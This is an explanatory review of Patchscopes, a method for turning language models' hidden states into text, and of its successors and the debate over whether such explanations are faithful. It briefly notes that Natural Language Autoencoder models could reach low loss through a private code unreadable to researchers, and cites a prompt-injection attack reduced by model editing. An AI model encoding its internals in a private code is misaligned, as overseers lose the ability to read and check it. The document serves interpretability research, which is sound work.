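# Patchscopes after 2024: reception, successor methods and the dispute over models explaining their own hidden states

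## What is Patchscopes, and how was its release received?

Patchscopes is a method for finding out what a language model's internal numbers encode as it processes a text. A researcher copies the numbers for one word into a second run of a language model, where a different text prompts the model to describe that word, and reads what it writes next. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) presents the method as a framework, because changing the second text or where the numbers are inserted produces a different tool. Asma Ghandeharioun and Avi Caciularu of Google Research share first authorship. Their co-authors are Adam Pearce, Lucas Dixon and Mor Geva, who is also at Tel Aviv University. The work belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks.

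### Hidden representations and the older ways of reading them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (Vicuna 13B, one of the models in the paper, has 40). Each layer computes a new vector for the token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector for "Wales" starts out representing only the word itself and can pick up, layer by layer, that the phrase is about a particular princess. These vectors, one per token per layer, are the model's hidden representations, often called activations. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token.

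Nobody can directly read the vectors a language model computes between its input and output. The logit lens, proposed in 2020 by a blogger writing as nostalgebraist, applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from a middle layer to rank the tokens the model would predict if the computation stopped there. For example, when a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, the token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and reach first place by the last layer (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). But a middle layer may not store information in the format the last layer uses, and the output from early layers is often hard to interpret. The tuned lens helps by adding a learned correction for each layer, though both lenses still return only single tokens.

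A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden representations of labelled texts to predict each text's label, such as whether a sentence is about a solid or a gas. If it works on new examples, the information is recoverable from the representations, though the model may never use it. Probes need labelled data and a fixed list of possible answers, so they cannot detect anything the researcher did not think to look for.

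### A Patchscope, step by step

Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed Patchscopes, which uses a language model to translate hidden states into words. In their conference slides, they take the text "Amazon's former CEO attended Oscars" and ask what information the vector for "CEO" holds.

1. The inspected model runs on this text, the source prompt, and the researcher saves its vector for "CEO" at some layer.
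2. A function f can transform the vector. This step is optional, and it matters mostly when the vector has to fit a different layer or a different model.
3. A second model, the verbalizer, starts on another text, the inspection prompt. Often it is just another copy of the inspected model. Here the inspection prompt is "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", a pattern that a language model will normally continue by repeating whatever stands in the last slot.
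4. At a chosen layer the researcher overwrites the verbalizer's vector for "?" with the saved one. This is the patching. The verbalizer then finishes its run, and the researcher reads the continuation.

The continuation in this case is "Jeff Bezos", a name that appears in neither prompt.

In the paper's notation, four things pick out the vector to inspect: the source prompt S, the token's position i, the inspected model M and the layer ℓ. A Patchscope is then a choice of five more, the quintuplet (T, i∗, f, M∗, ℓ∗), and the patch itself is the replacement

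h̄(i∗, ℓ∗) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

where h is the inspected model's vector and h̄ the verbalizer's. Everything above layer ℓ∗ runs as usual on the altered vector.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the "Diana" example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | the inspection prompt (the paper's "target prompt") | three names with descriptions, then "x" |
| i∗ | the position in T that receives the patch | "x", the last token |
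| f | the function that maps the saved vector into the verbalizer's space | the identity, i.e. no change |
| M∗ | the verbalizer (the paper's "target model") | Vicuna 13B, same as the inspected model |
| ℓ∗ | the verbalizer's layer at which the patch goes in | same as the source layer |

People tend to remember the "Diana" example. The source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the vectors come from its last token. The inspection prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each followed by a colon and a short encyclopedia-style description, and ends with a bare "x", so a model that follows the pattern will describe whatever vector is placed at "x". With vectors from layers 1 and 2, Vicuna 13B wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". With layer 3, it wrote "Country in Europe". With layer 4, it described a title held by queens, and with layer 5, the title of the Prince of Wales's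 wife. Diana's name appeared only at layer 6, along with the years of her birth and death, her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work. The natural reading is that the last token's vector incorporates the phrase from back to front, first "Wales", then "Princess of Wales", then the whole name.

A second example from the paper shows why that reading needs care. For "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B's vector from layer 1 led to a description of Great Britain, those from layers 2 to 4 led to Wall Street and the crash of 1929, and the one from layer 5 led to the Greek ruler. Presumably the layer 1 vector contained nothing about Britain, and the verbalizer completed "Great" to a familiar name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that the computation after the patch can add information, so the method does not guarantee that the vector stored everything in the output. Diana's dates, for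 instance, may have come from the verbalizer's own memory once the vector had supplied her identity. The set-up does rule out any further leak from the source prompt, since the verbalizer never processes that text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information *can be decoded* from the vector with the help of the layers above the patch.

The word "unifying" in the paper's subtitle refers to a separate contribution, which is to show that several older techniques are settings of the same five choices. The logit lens uses the source prompt as the inspection prompt and patches the unchanged vector into the last layer, so that only the unembedding matrix is left to apply. The tuned lens does the same, except that f is a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector). Causal tracing, which checks whether restoring one vector in a noise-corrupted run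 brings back the right answer, also fits, with the corrupted prompt as T. Probes do not fit, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues mark them as "N/A" in their comparison. In the published abstract, they claim "many" prior methods as instances, a qualifier that the preprint's abstract lacked.

### The 2024 experiments

The experiments used open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. The first tested how early in a model's layers the next token can be recovered. The researchers patched vectors from 2,000 text samples into the word-repetition prompt and counted how often the top-ranked token matched the inspected model's actual prediction. From layer 10 upwards, the Patchscope beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models (LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B), with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, every method did much worse, and the tuned lens did best.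 The researchers acknowledge that the Patchscope uses more computation than the lenses in this comparison. It patches each vector in at the layer the vector came from, so all the remaining layers process it, while the lenses map it directly to the output.

The researchers compared a Patchscope with probes on attribute extraction. They took facts such as "the largest city of the United States is New York City", ran GPT-J on Wikipedia passages that mention the subject, and patched the subject's last-token vector into a prompt like "The largest city in x". They kept only facts that GPT-J could complete from an ordinary prompt, and counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared within 20 tokens. Across 12 kinds of fact and 1,453 data points, the Patchscope was significantly more accurate than a trained logistic-regression probe on six, the probe was better on one, and the other five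 showed no significant difference. The Patchscope scored 47.8% against the probe's 5.0% for a company's CEO, and 63.8% against 5.1% for the country a food comes from. These gaps are probably due partly to how badly a probe does when it must learn many possible answers from few examples (half of the tasks had fewer than 40 data points). But the Patchscope also did better on a task with few possible answers, scoring 91.9% against 73.8% on whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

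These percentages depend on a generous scoring rule. For each source layer, the researchers tried patching into every layer of the verbalizer and counted a success if any of these patches produced the right answer. They then averaged over source layers. In contrast, they scored the probe on only one prediction per source layer.

To go beyond single examples like Diana, Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the description prompt on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in a question-answering dataset, and measured word overlap with Wikipedia's descriptions. Overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. One likely cause of the fall is an artefact of the method that they call placeholder contamination. When the patch is inserted at a later layer, the layers below it have already processed the original "x", and the tokens that follow can still draw on that. With Vicuna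 13B's vectors for "Paris Hilton", the output described a socialite and television personality at layers 5 and 6, but from layer 7 on it consisted of remarks about variables and placeholders.

The researchers also tried a larger verbalizer. Patching from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B generally brought the descriptions closer to Wikipedia's. Using a larger verbalizer did not help much in the Pythia family, where the smaller model had already done better than the larger one.

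The last experiment used patching to correct wrong answers. Vicuna 13B could often answer two questions separately, such as who made Visual Basic and who runs Microsoft, but fail when they were combined, as in "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The source prompt and the inspection prompt are both this sentence. The researcher takes the vector at its last token, which by some layer probably encodes Microsoft, and patches it in just before "the company that created", so that the model in effect completes "The current CEO of Microsoft". Accuracy rose from 19.57% for plain generation to 50%. Prompting the model for step-by-step reasoning gave 35.71%, according to the authors' slides.

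The result is based on only 46 of 1,104 candidate queries, those for which the model could answer both halves. The improvement is therefore from 9 right answers to 23, and 33 of the 46 queries start from a food's country of origin. The step-by-step figure of 35.71% does not match any whole number out of 46, which suggests that it comes from a somewhat different set of queries. The scoring rule was also looser than in the attribute test. A query counted as solved if any pair of source layer and patch layer gave the answer, so a 40-layer model had up to 1,600 attempts, compared with one for plain generation. The method also requires someone to know where to divide the sentence. *Auto-Patching* (2025), a follow-up that tries to automate the choice of vectors to patch, criticises this manual splitting as possibly impractical in real applications.

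### Reception

The preprint came out in January 2024. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) announced the framework more widely on 11 April in *Patchscopes*, a post on Google Research's blog, calling it "a breakthrough in understanding how language models work". They also wrote that they were excited about using it to detect and correct hallucinations, the fluent false statements that language models produce, but none of the 2024 experiments tested this use. They were more cautious about the multi-hop result, which they described as an illustration, not a general correction method.

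*Patchscopes* received little press coverage. Analytics India Magazine ran a short article that mostly restated the blog post, under a subheading about understanding hallucinations. Researchers were quicker to take up the method. In May 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a survey of interpretability techniques, already covered it alongside the logit lens. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted *Patchscopes* as a poster for its July meeting.

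That same month, some of the authors and other Google colleagues published an interactive version, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), which lets readers step through the examples layer by layer. They are more reserved than the blog post and call their findings "by no means conclusive". The Patchscope outperforms the probe in early layers on seven of the eight attribute tasks they display, but on four of those seven the probe does better in some later layers. They also acknowledge that they have no general guidelines for choosing prompts and layers. Their rules of thumb are to start with the same layer on both sides and to place the patch late in the inspection prompt, which limits contamination, but complicated questions may require trying many configurations. Unlike the paper, they always patch into the first layer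 in their version of the Diana example. The layer at which a name emerges may therefore depend partly on the set-up, so "layer 6" may not be a property of Vicuna alone.

By November 2026, Patchscopes was an established part of the standard account of the field. Barez and colleagues, whose survey asks whether mechanistic interpretability makes AI systems safer, give it its own subsection and present it as the next step after the lenses. A matrix may be too simple to turn a vector into language, so Patchscopes uses the language model to do it. Geva, a Patchscopes co-author, is a senior advisor on the survey. Barez and colleagues stress that an ordinary language model has never been trained to process a vector from elsewhere in the middle of its prompt, and that the patch can push its internal state outside the range that training covered. The vector's most prominent content may still come through,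 while other important parts are distorted or lost. The survey then discusses LatentQA, a later method that trains the verbalizer for the task.

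## How have researchers used and extended the method?

### Tracing multi-step questions through the layers

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used patching to correct models' answers to some two-step questions, but they did not establish why models fail on them. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to look for the cause. Mor Geva is a co-author of both papers. One question in *Hopping Too Late* is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To reason its way to the answer, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the "bridge entity", who appears in neither the question nor the answer, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

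The researchers built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance from the words "The spouse of Imagine is" alone. They tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled a few hundred questions it answered correctly and a few hundred it got wrong despite answering correctly when asked for each fact separately. They then patched the vectors for "Imagine" and for the final "is" into the description prompt from the Diana example, and checked whether any of three generated texts named Lennon or Ono.

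For correctly answered questions, the bridge entity appeared at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the final answer appeared at "is" in 71% to 86%. In the five smaller models, the bridge entity first appeared between layers 5 and 9 on average, and the final answer between layers 13 and 17. The order was the same in the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, but the averages, layers 27 and 31, were much closer together relative to the model's depth. Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers identify Lennon, the middle layers pass that information to the last token, and the later layers look up the spouse.

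This account suggests that the model may fail when it identifies Lennon too late, because the remaining layers may not store the fact about his wife. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in the wrongly answered questions, but only by 0.2 to 3 layers. The researchers tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They recorded a vector at a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the vector at the same token in an earlier layer, which gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. For 32% to 66% of the wrongly answered questions, depending on the model and the token, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

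The 66% figure comes from Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer model with about 500 possible pairs of layers. Trying that many pairs will produce some correct answers by luck, so the figure is weak evidence that the model had run out of layers. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to get answers, and they expect step-by-step prompting to work far better.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, ran the same Patchscope on questions with up to four steps, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Their two-step averages agreed with the earlier study. But on four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). Among individual Llama 3 questions for which both could be decoded, the answer came first in 37% of two-step, 46% of three-step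 and 70% of four-step questions. They attribute this to shallow layers recalling many associated facts at once, sometimes including the final answer, and attention in deeper layers then selecting among them. On this view, back-patching works by strengthening the early recall.

*Hopping Too Late* shows hints of the same inversion. In three of its six models, the answer appeared at the last token in an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity did. Still, the evidence for inversion is not very strong. GPT-J shows no inversion in the four-step averages, where the first bridge entity appears at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. In Llama 3, the gap shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.8 layers once Liu and colleagues filter out noisy generations. They also tested the effect of replacing single vectors with corrupted ones. In Llama 3, corrupting the last tokens affected the answer much less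 than corrupting the subject, so the early signal may matter little in the model where inversion is clearest.

Both studies also treat the first layer from which the verbalizer writes a name as the layer at which the inspected model has computed it. But the verbalizer may supply Ono from its own training when the vector encodes only Lennon, as it may have supplied Diana's dates. A strict step-by-step order is probably too simple an account, but a Patchscope alone can't establish a better one.

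### SelfIE, a near-simultaneous design

In March 2024, two months after the Patchscopes preprint, a group at Columbia University published almost the same idea. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) write the inspection prompt as a request instead of a pattern to continue. Placeholder tokens take the place of the message, and the model's reply begins with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They put the same vector into five placeholders, always at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. They hypothesise that this works even for vectors from much later layers because each layer adds its output to a running sum, which would give all layers a common format. The logit lens's poor results in early layers suggest that the layers share a format only partly.

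They also try to separate what the vector contributed from what the verbalizer added. Each generated word gets a relevancy score, which is its probability with the vector in place minus its probability without it:

score(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | I, t₍<ᵢ₎, h) − P(tᵢ | I, t₍<ᵢ₎)

where I is the inspection prompt, t₍<ᵢ₎ is the text generated so far and h is the inserted vector. Suppose the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If the vector encodes only the mountain, "Mount Everest" should score high and the rest low, since a model that has already written "Mount Everest" is likely to continue that way anyway. The score measures how much a word depends on the vector, though, and a misreading can depend on it just as much as a correct reading.

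Chen and colleagues then used the explanations to edit models. Their Supervised Control method adjusts the weights of a single layer to minimise the squared difference between its output and a vector that has the desired explanation. In Reinforcement Control, which needs no target vector, a person or a program rates the explanation of the layer's current output, and training steers the layer away from outputs with bad ratings. They report that removing harmful knowledge in this way reduced the success rate of a prompt-injection attack by 84.66%.

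### Vectors that belong to no single token

The patched vector does not have to come from a token in either method. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this to study fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, more specialised data. Their Activation Difference Lens runs the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtracts one set of vectors from the other. Most of what the two models represent about the text should cancel out. The researchers then read the difference with the logit lens and with the word-repetition Patchscope, using the fine-tuned model as the verbalizer.

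A difference between two vectors has no natural size, so the researchers rescale it to the typical length of the fine-tuned model's vectors at that layer. They then multiply it by a "steering strength" λ, whose value they have to search for.

Researchers have also used the method to interpret sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to approximate each hidden representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, ideally stands for one concept. To identify that concept, researchers usually have a large language model propose a label from the texts that activate the feature most. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) instead patched the feature's direction into the question 'What is the meaning of the word "X"?'. They got contradictory explanations when they scaled the vector too low, and explanations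 generic enough to fit almost any word when they scaled it too high.

Llama 70B judged that these self-explanations agreed with the existing labels for only about half of the features tested in Gemma 2B. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. Under a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only the existing label in 9. Under a stricter standard, those counts were 20 and 21. The existing labels came from GPT-3.5, a weak model even then, so this was not a hard test. The method also tends to give a word's meaning when the feature is about its spelling. For a feature that responds to words beginning with "Char", one explanation was about giving gifts, presumably because of the word "charity".

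Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, replaced the search for a good scale with a little training. They keep the language model frozen and learn only the mapping f, which the 2024 experiments mostly left as the identity. Their simplest useful version is

f(h) = αh + b

where α is one number and b is a vector, for a total of 4,097 learned numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The training data are vectors that already have descriptions, such as labelled sparse autoencoder features, and the adapter learns to make the verbalizer produce the description.

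The researchers estimate that b accounts for about 85% of their best adapter's gain. Learning α alone reduced the error on held-out feature labels from 4.83 to 4.54, and adding b reduced it to 1.79. Since b is the same for every input, it cannot hold information about any particular vector. It probably moves the input into a range that the verbalizer can process, though some of the gain may come just from the verbalizer learning the style of the labels.

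On a test with Wikipedia topics, the right topic was the closest match to the generated description 94% of the time with an adapter of 16.8 million learned numbers, 79% with the 4,097-number version, and 1% without training. But the smaller adapter transferred better: after training only on Wikipedia topics, it produced working descriptions of sparse autoencoder features 39% of the time, compared with 22% for the larger one. Pepper and colleagues also recovered bridge entities, as in the John Lennon example, including some that appeared in neither the prompt nor the response.

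### Training the verbalizer on labelled answers

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains the verbalizer to read vectors. The verbalizer and the inspected model start as the same model, but training changes only the verbalizer, so this is no longer quite a model explaining itself.

The difficulty is to find training data, because nobody has a list of hidden representations with correct descriptions. The researchers get around this by controlling what the inspected model is thinking about:

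1. They give the inspected model an instruction, for example to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and save its vectors.
2. Another language model, which can see the instruction, writes a question and an answer about it. For this example, the question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer describes self-assured victory.
3. The verbalizer receives the vectors and the question, and fine-tuning teaches it to produce the answer.

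In some of these 16,732 examples, the verbalizer gets only vectors from the conversation after the instruction. Otherwise, it could learn to recover the instruction's words from the instruction's own vectors without learning how an instruction affects what comes later. Even so, the answers describe what the instruction should have put into the vectors, and nobody checks that it is there.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept this scheme and expanded the training data to about a million examples. To the LatentQA data they added seven classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?". They also added a task in which the verbalizer receives the vectors for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict the tokens just before or just after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. More varied training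 data generally improved results, and the full mixture performed best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Training takes only about 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Training a verbalizer to predict the preceding tokens also directly trains it in text inversion, which means reconstructing the input from its vectors. A verbalizer with this skill could answer many questions by reconstructing the text and reasoning from it.

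Activation Oracles also deal with the problem of scale, by a fixed rule. For each placeholder token i, the inserted vector vᵢ changes the verbalizer's own vector hᵢ to

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing vᵢ by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ makes it as long as the vector already there. An ordinary activation, a difference between two models and a sparse autoencoder feature are therefore all added at the same strength. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues note that tuning λ for the Activation Difference Lens took about 100 trial runs. Rescaling vᵢ discards any information in its length. Patchscopes and LatentQA overwrite hᵢ, but Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to it because overwriting made the verbalizer's activations grow excessively during training.

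### Training by reconstruction

Researchers can only use labelled answers to teach a verbalizer about things they already know how to put into a vector. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, which don't use labelled answers in the main stage of training. Adam Pearce co-wrote both this paper and Patchscopes.

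The method pairs the verbalizer with a second model, the reconstructor. The verbalizer reads a vector h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to produce h again. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor and E is the average over vectors and over the descriptions that the verbalizer generates for them. If a description leaves out something important about the vector, the reconstructor has to guess, and the error goes up. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to better reconstructions earn a higher reward.

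The researchers could not start from copies of the inspected model without further training, because the verbalizer wrote nonsense when it received a vector from a later layer in place of a word. Barez and colleagues describe a milder form of this weakness in Patchscopes. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both models on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the text up to a given token, the verbalizer learned to produce the summary from that token's vector, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vector from the summary. This fine-tuning also helps keep the descriptions readable, as does a penalty for drifting too far during reinforcement learning, since the models could achieve an equally low loss with a private code.

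Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − μ‖²

where μ is the average of all the vectors. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned μ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reached 0.6 to 0.8. A text of a few paragraphs thus allows the reconstructor to recover most of the variation between vectors, but 20% to 40% of it is still missing. The missing part need not be unimportant, because the formula weights directions by how much they vary and takes no account of how much the model relies on them. Scores for different models are also hard to compare. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of how informative they were.

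The reconstructor also turns text back into vectors. The researchers can edit a description, reconstruct a vector from each version, and add the difference between the two vectors to the inspected model's activations. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way, Opus 4.6 changed its verse to match about half the time.

| Method | What researchers train | Training signal | How the vector enters the verbalizer |
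| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patchscopes | nothing | none | overwrites one token's vector, at any layer |
| SelfIE | nothing | none | overwrites five placeholders at layer 3 |
| Adapters | the mapping f | existing descriptions of vectors | replaces a word's embedding, before the first layer |
| LatentQA | the verbalizer | answers about a known instruction | replaces embeddings, before the first layer |
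| Activation Oracles | the verbalizer | answers, classifications and neighbouring text | added to placeholders after the second layer |
| Natural Language Autoencoders | the verbalizer and a reconstructor | how well the text allows the vector to be rebuilt | replaces a word's embedding, before the first layer |

In papers on trained methods, Patchscopes or SelfIE now usually serves as the untrained baseline, and it usually loses. Pan and colleagues report a lead of 38.2 percentage points over Patchscopes. The gap depends heavily on the task. In the adapter experiments, training raised the score from 1% to 94% on Wikipedia topics, but only from 30% to 46% on one set of sparse autoencoder features. The name can also be misleading, because Karvonen and colleagues use "PatchScopes" to mean an Activation Oracle without the training. Their version presumably gets the oracle's questions and injection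 rule instead of the example-based prompts from 2024. This comparison fairly measures what the training adds, but a Patchscope with a prompt and layers chosen for the task might do considerably better.

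## Do the explanations report what the hidden state contains?

A verbalizer can give the right answer without reading it from the inspected model's vectors. Suppose the inspected model processes "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer receives the resulting vectors and outputs that this person comes from Pakistan. The inspected model may have learned facts about this man and encoded them in the vectors. Or the vectors may encode little beyond the input text, which the researcher already has, and the verbalizer may have inferred the country from the name. An explanation can draw on the input text and on what either model learned in training, and the output looks the same in each case.

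In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by reading its input or prompting it.

### A model that sees only the text

Li and colleagues took six attribute tasks that earlier papers had used to evaluate Patchscopes and LatentQA, such as naming a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They used Llama 3.1 8B as both the inspected model and the verbalizer. They also gave the same model just the source text and the question, with no vectors. This text-only model and LatentQA both averaged 0.64 (64% of answers right), while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

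The Patchscopes figure is unstable. The average rose to 0.49 when the researchers reran the Llama test with jobs running one after another instead of in parallel on separate GPUs. They attribute the change to non-determinism and count it against the method. The new average is still well below the text-only score.

Because LatentQA and the text-only model tie on these tasks, high scores are weak evidence of privileged information. The verbalizer and the model it explains are copies of each other and know the same facts, so a right answer could come from either, and the scores don't show which. The text-only comparison also doesn't cover one use of Patchscopes, which is finding the layer at which a model has worked out who aName refers to. Anyone who reads "Diana, Princess of Wales" knows who is meant, but the text doesn't reveal that layer. Li and colleagues accept that such tasks can show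 whether a model has dropped information about its input during processing.

### Text inversion

To test whether a verbalizer could recover the input text from the vectors, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct it, using 8.8 million passages. Llama 3 recovered the wording almost perfectly when given the layer 15 vectors of all the tokens in a text. Reconstructions from a single token's vector kept the structure but lost the details. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

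The researchers then gave the reconstructed texts and the questions to an ordinary Llama 3 that received no vectors. With reconstructions from all tokens, it averaged 0.64, the same as LatentQA, which receives the vectors of all tokens. With reconstructions from a single vector, it averaged 0.31 using the better of two inversion models. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with 32 attempts per vector, but only 0.10 with one attempt at one layer.

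Text inversion is therefore enough to account for LatentQA's scores on these tasks, though the experiment doesn't establish that the verbalizer works this way. Text inversion explains Patchscopes' scores less completely. When the task was to name a star's constellation, for example, the reconstructed texts led to the right answer in 5% of cases, compared with 28% for Patchscopes.

### Invented people

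Both models store facts about real countries and athletes. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA to give the inspected model facts that the verbalizer lacks. The dataset covers 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the inspected model on 500 biographies and interviews per person and did not train the verbalizer on them. The source prompt contained only "My name is" and the person's name, so the attributes could reach the verbalizer only through the vectors.

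In the basic version, the attributes fit the names: Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but deals out the attributes at random, so that Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy the attributes are made up too, and Gravos Brixuna of Veloria likes Zephyrball. These are the average scores over the six attributes for Llama 3:

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
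| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonaQA | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizers did best when they could guess from the name. This was clearest for countries in the shuffled version, where LatentQA's verbalizer named the country that the inspected model had learned in 3% of cases and the country from the unshuffled list in 94%. It apparently recovered the name from the vectors and answered "Pakistan" for Aziz, although the inspected model had learned "France".

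The verbalizers may be only partly responsible for the zeros on the fantasy version. The inspected model had learned most of the facts, getting between 50% and 92% right when prompted directly, depending on the attribute. But a model that has only read "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not have retrieved a favourite sport yet. The test is also hard because the verbalizer would have to spell out words like "Zephyrball" that it has never come across. On a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten possible values per attribute, a probe trained on layer 15 vectors was right about 25% of the time, where guessing evenly among ten values would give 10%. The vectors therefore probably contained some of the facts, but weakly.

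The verbalizers' failure in the reverse experiment is harder to excuse. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on the fantasy biographies and used it to interpret vectors from an ordinary Llama 3, which had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer should score 0. Patchscopes averaged 0.37 and LatentQA 0.27, about the same as when the inspected model had also learned the facts (0.35 and 0.24). Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, since there were so few possible values. But the vectors could contain nothing about these people beyond their names, and the verbalizer supplied the rest from its own training.

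They also ran a version of the Diana experiment on the shuffled people, with descriptions of other people as the examples in the inspection prompt. An ordinary Llama 3 verbalizer gave the right attribute at most 3% of the time at each of the first ten layers, whether or not the inspected model had learned the facts. When the verbalizer had learned them too, the rate was 19% to 35%. This strengthens the suspicion that Diana's dates came from the verbalizer, even if the vector identified her.

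A verbalizer from a different model family would better separate its own knowledge from that of the model it explains, but this approach has worked badly so far. Ministral, trained with LatentQA's method on Llama 3's vectors, scored no more than 0.20 on any of the six original attribute tasks, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate. All their experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters. They conclude only that evaluations need controls like these, not that verbalizers are useless.

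### How much is luck?

Patchscopes did better than LatentQA on the shuffled people, and most of its score came from two attributes, sport and board game. This is probably because Li and colleagues kept the scoring rule from the 2024 attribute experiments, under which one right answer from any of the verbalizer's 32 layers is enough.

Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of naming the right sport by luck, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one hit is then

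1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

A verbalizer that uses no information from the vector would score 81%. Even with a 1% chance of success per attempt, it would score 28%. The true inflation is smaller because patching the same vector into neighbouring layers often produces similar text, so the attempts are not independent, but how much smaller has to be measured.

Li and colleagues put each question to an ordinary Llama 3 with no vectors, 32 times with different random seeds, and applied the same rule. In a separate check, they ran Patchscopes on a model that had learned the unshuffled attributes, but scored the answers against the shuffled ones, which that model had never been taught.

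| Test, scored against the shuffled attributes | Sport | Board game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patchscopes, inspected model learned these attributes | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes, inspected model learned different attributes | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 32 text-only answers, no vectors | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The score barely depends on whether the inspected model knows the answer. The text-only model scores slightly lower. Li and colleagues attribute this to its wordy replies, because an answer counts only if it appears within the first 20 tokens.

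This criticism applies most to tasks with few plausible answers, such as whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Luck can't explain the 2024 result on company CEOs, because a random name is almost never right. The concern with that result is that the verbalizer may have produced the names from what it learned in training rather than from the hidden state.

The any-layer rule can be defensible if a paper also reports what guessing would score under it. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) do this in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* for Concept Lens, a method that proposes candidate phrases and ranks them by how well they match a vector. They count a hit at any layer within a fixed band, but also score a random ranking the same way. They also swap one concept's vector with another's inside the model and find that its answers shift accordingly. A description that sounds right but has no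 connection to the model's computation should fail that test.

### Purple broccoli

A verbalizer's learned associations can also override information in the source prompt. In *Faithful-Patchscopes* (February 2026), Gong, Yang and colleagues took the vector for "broccoli" from the source prompt "Here is a purple broccoli" and patched it into the question "The color of x is green or purple?". The model answered "green".

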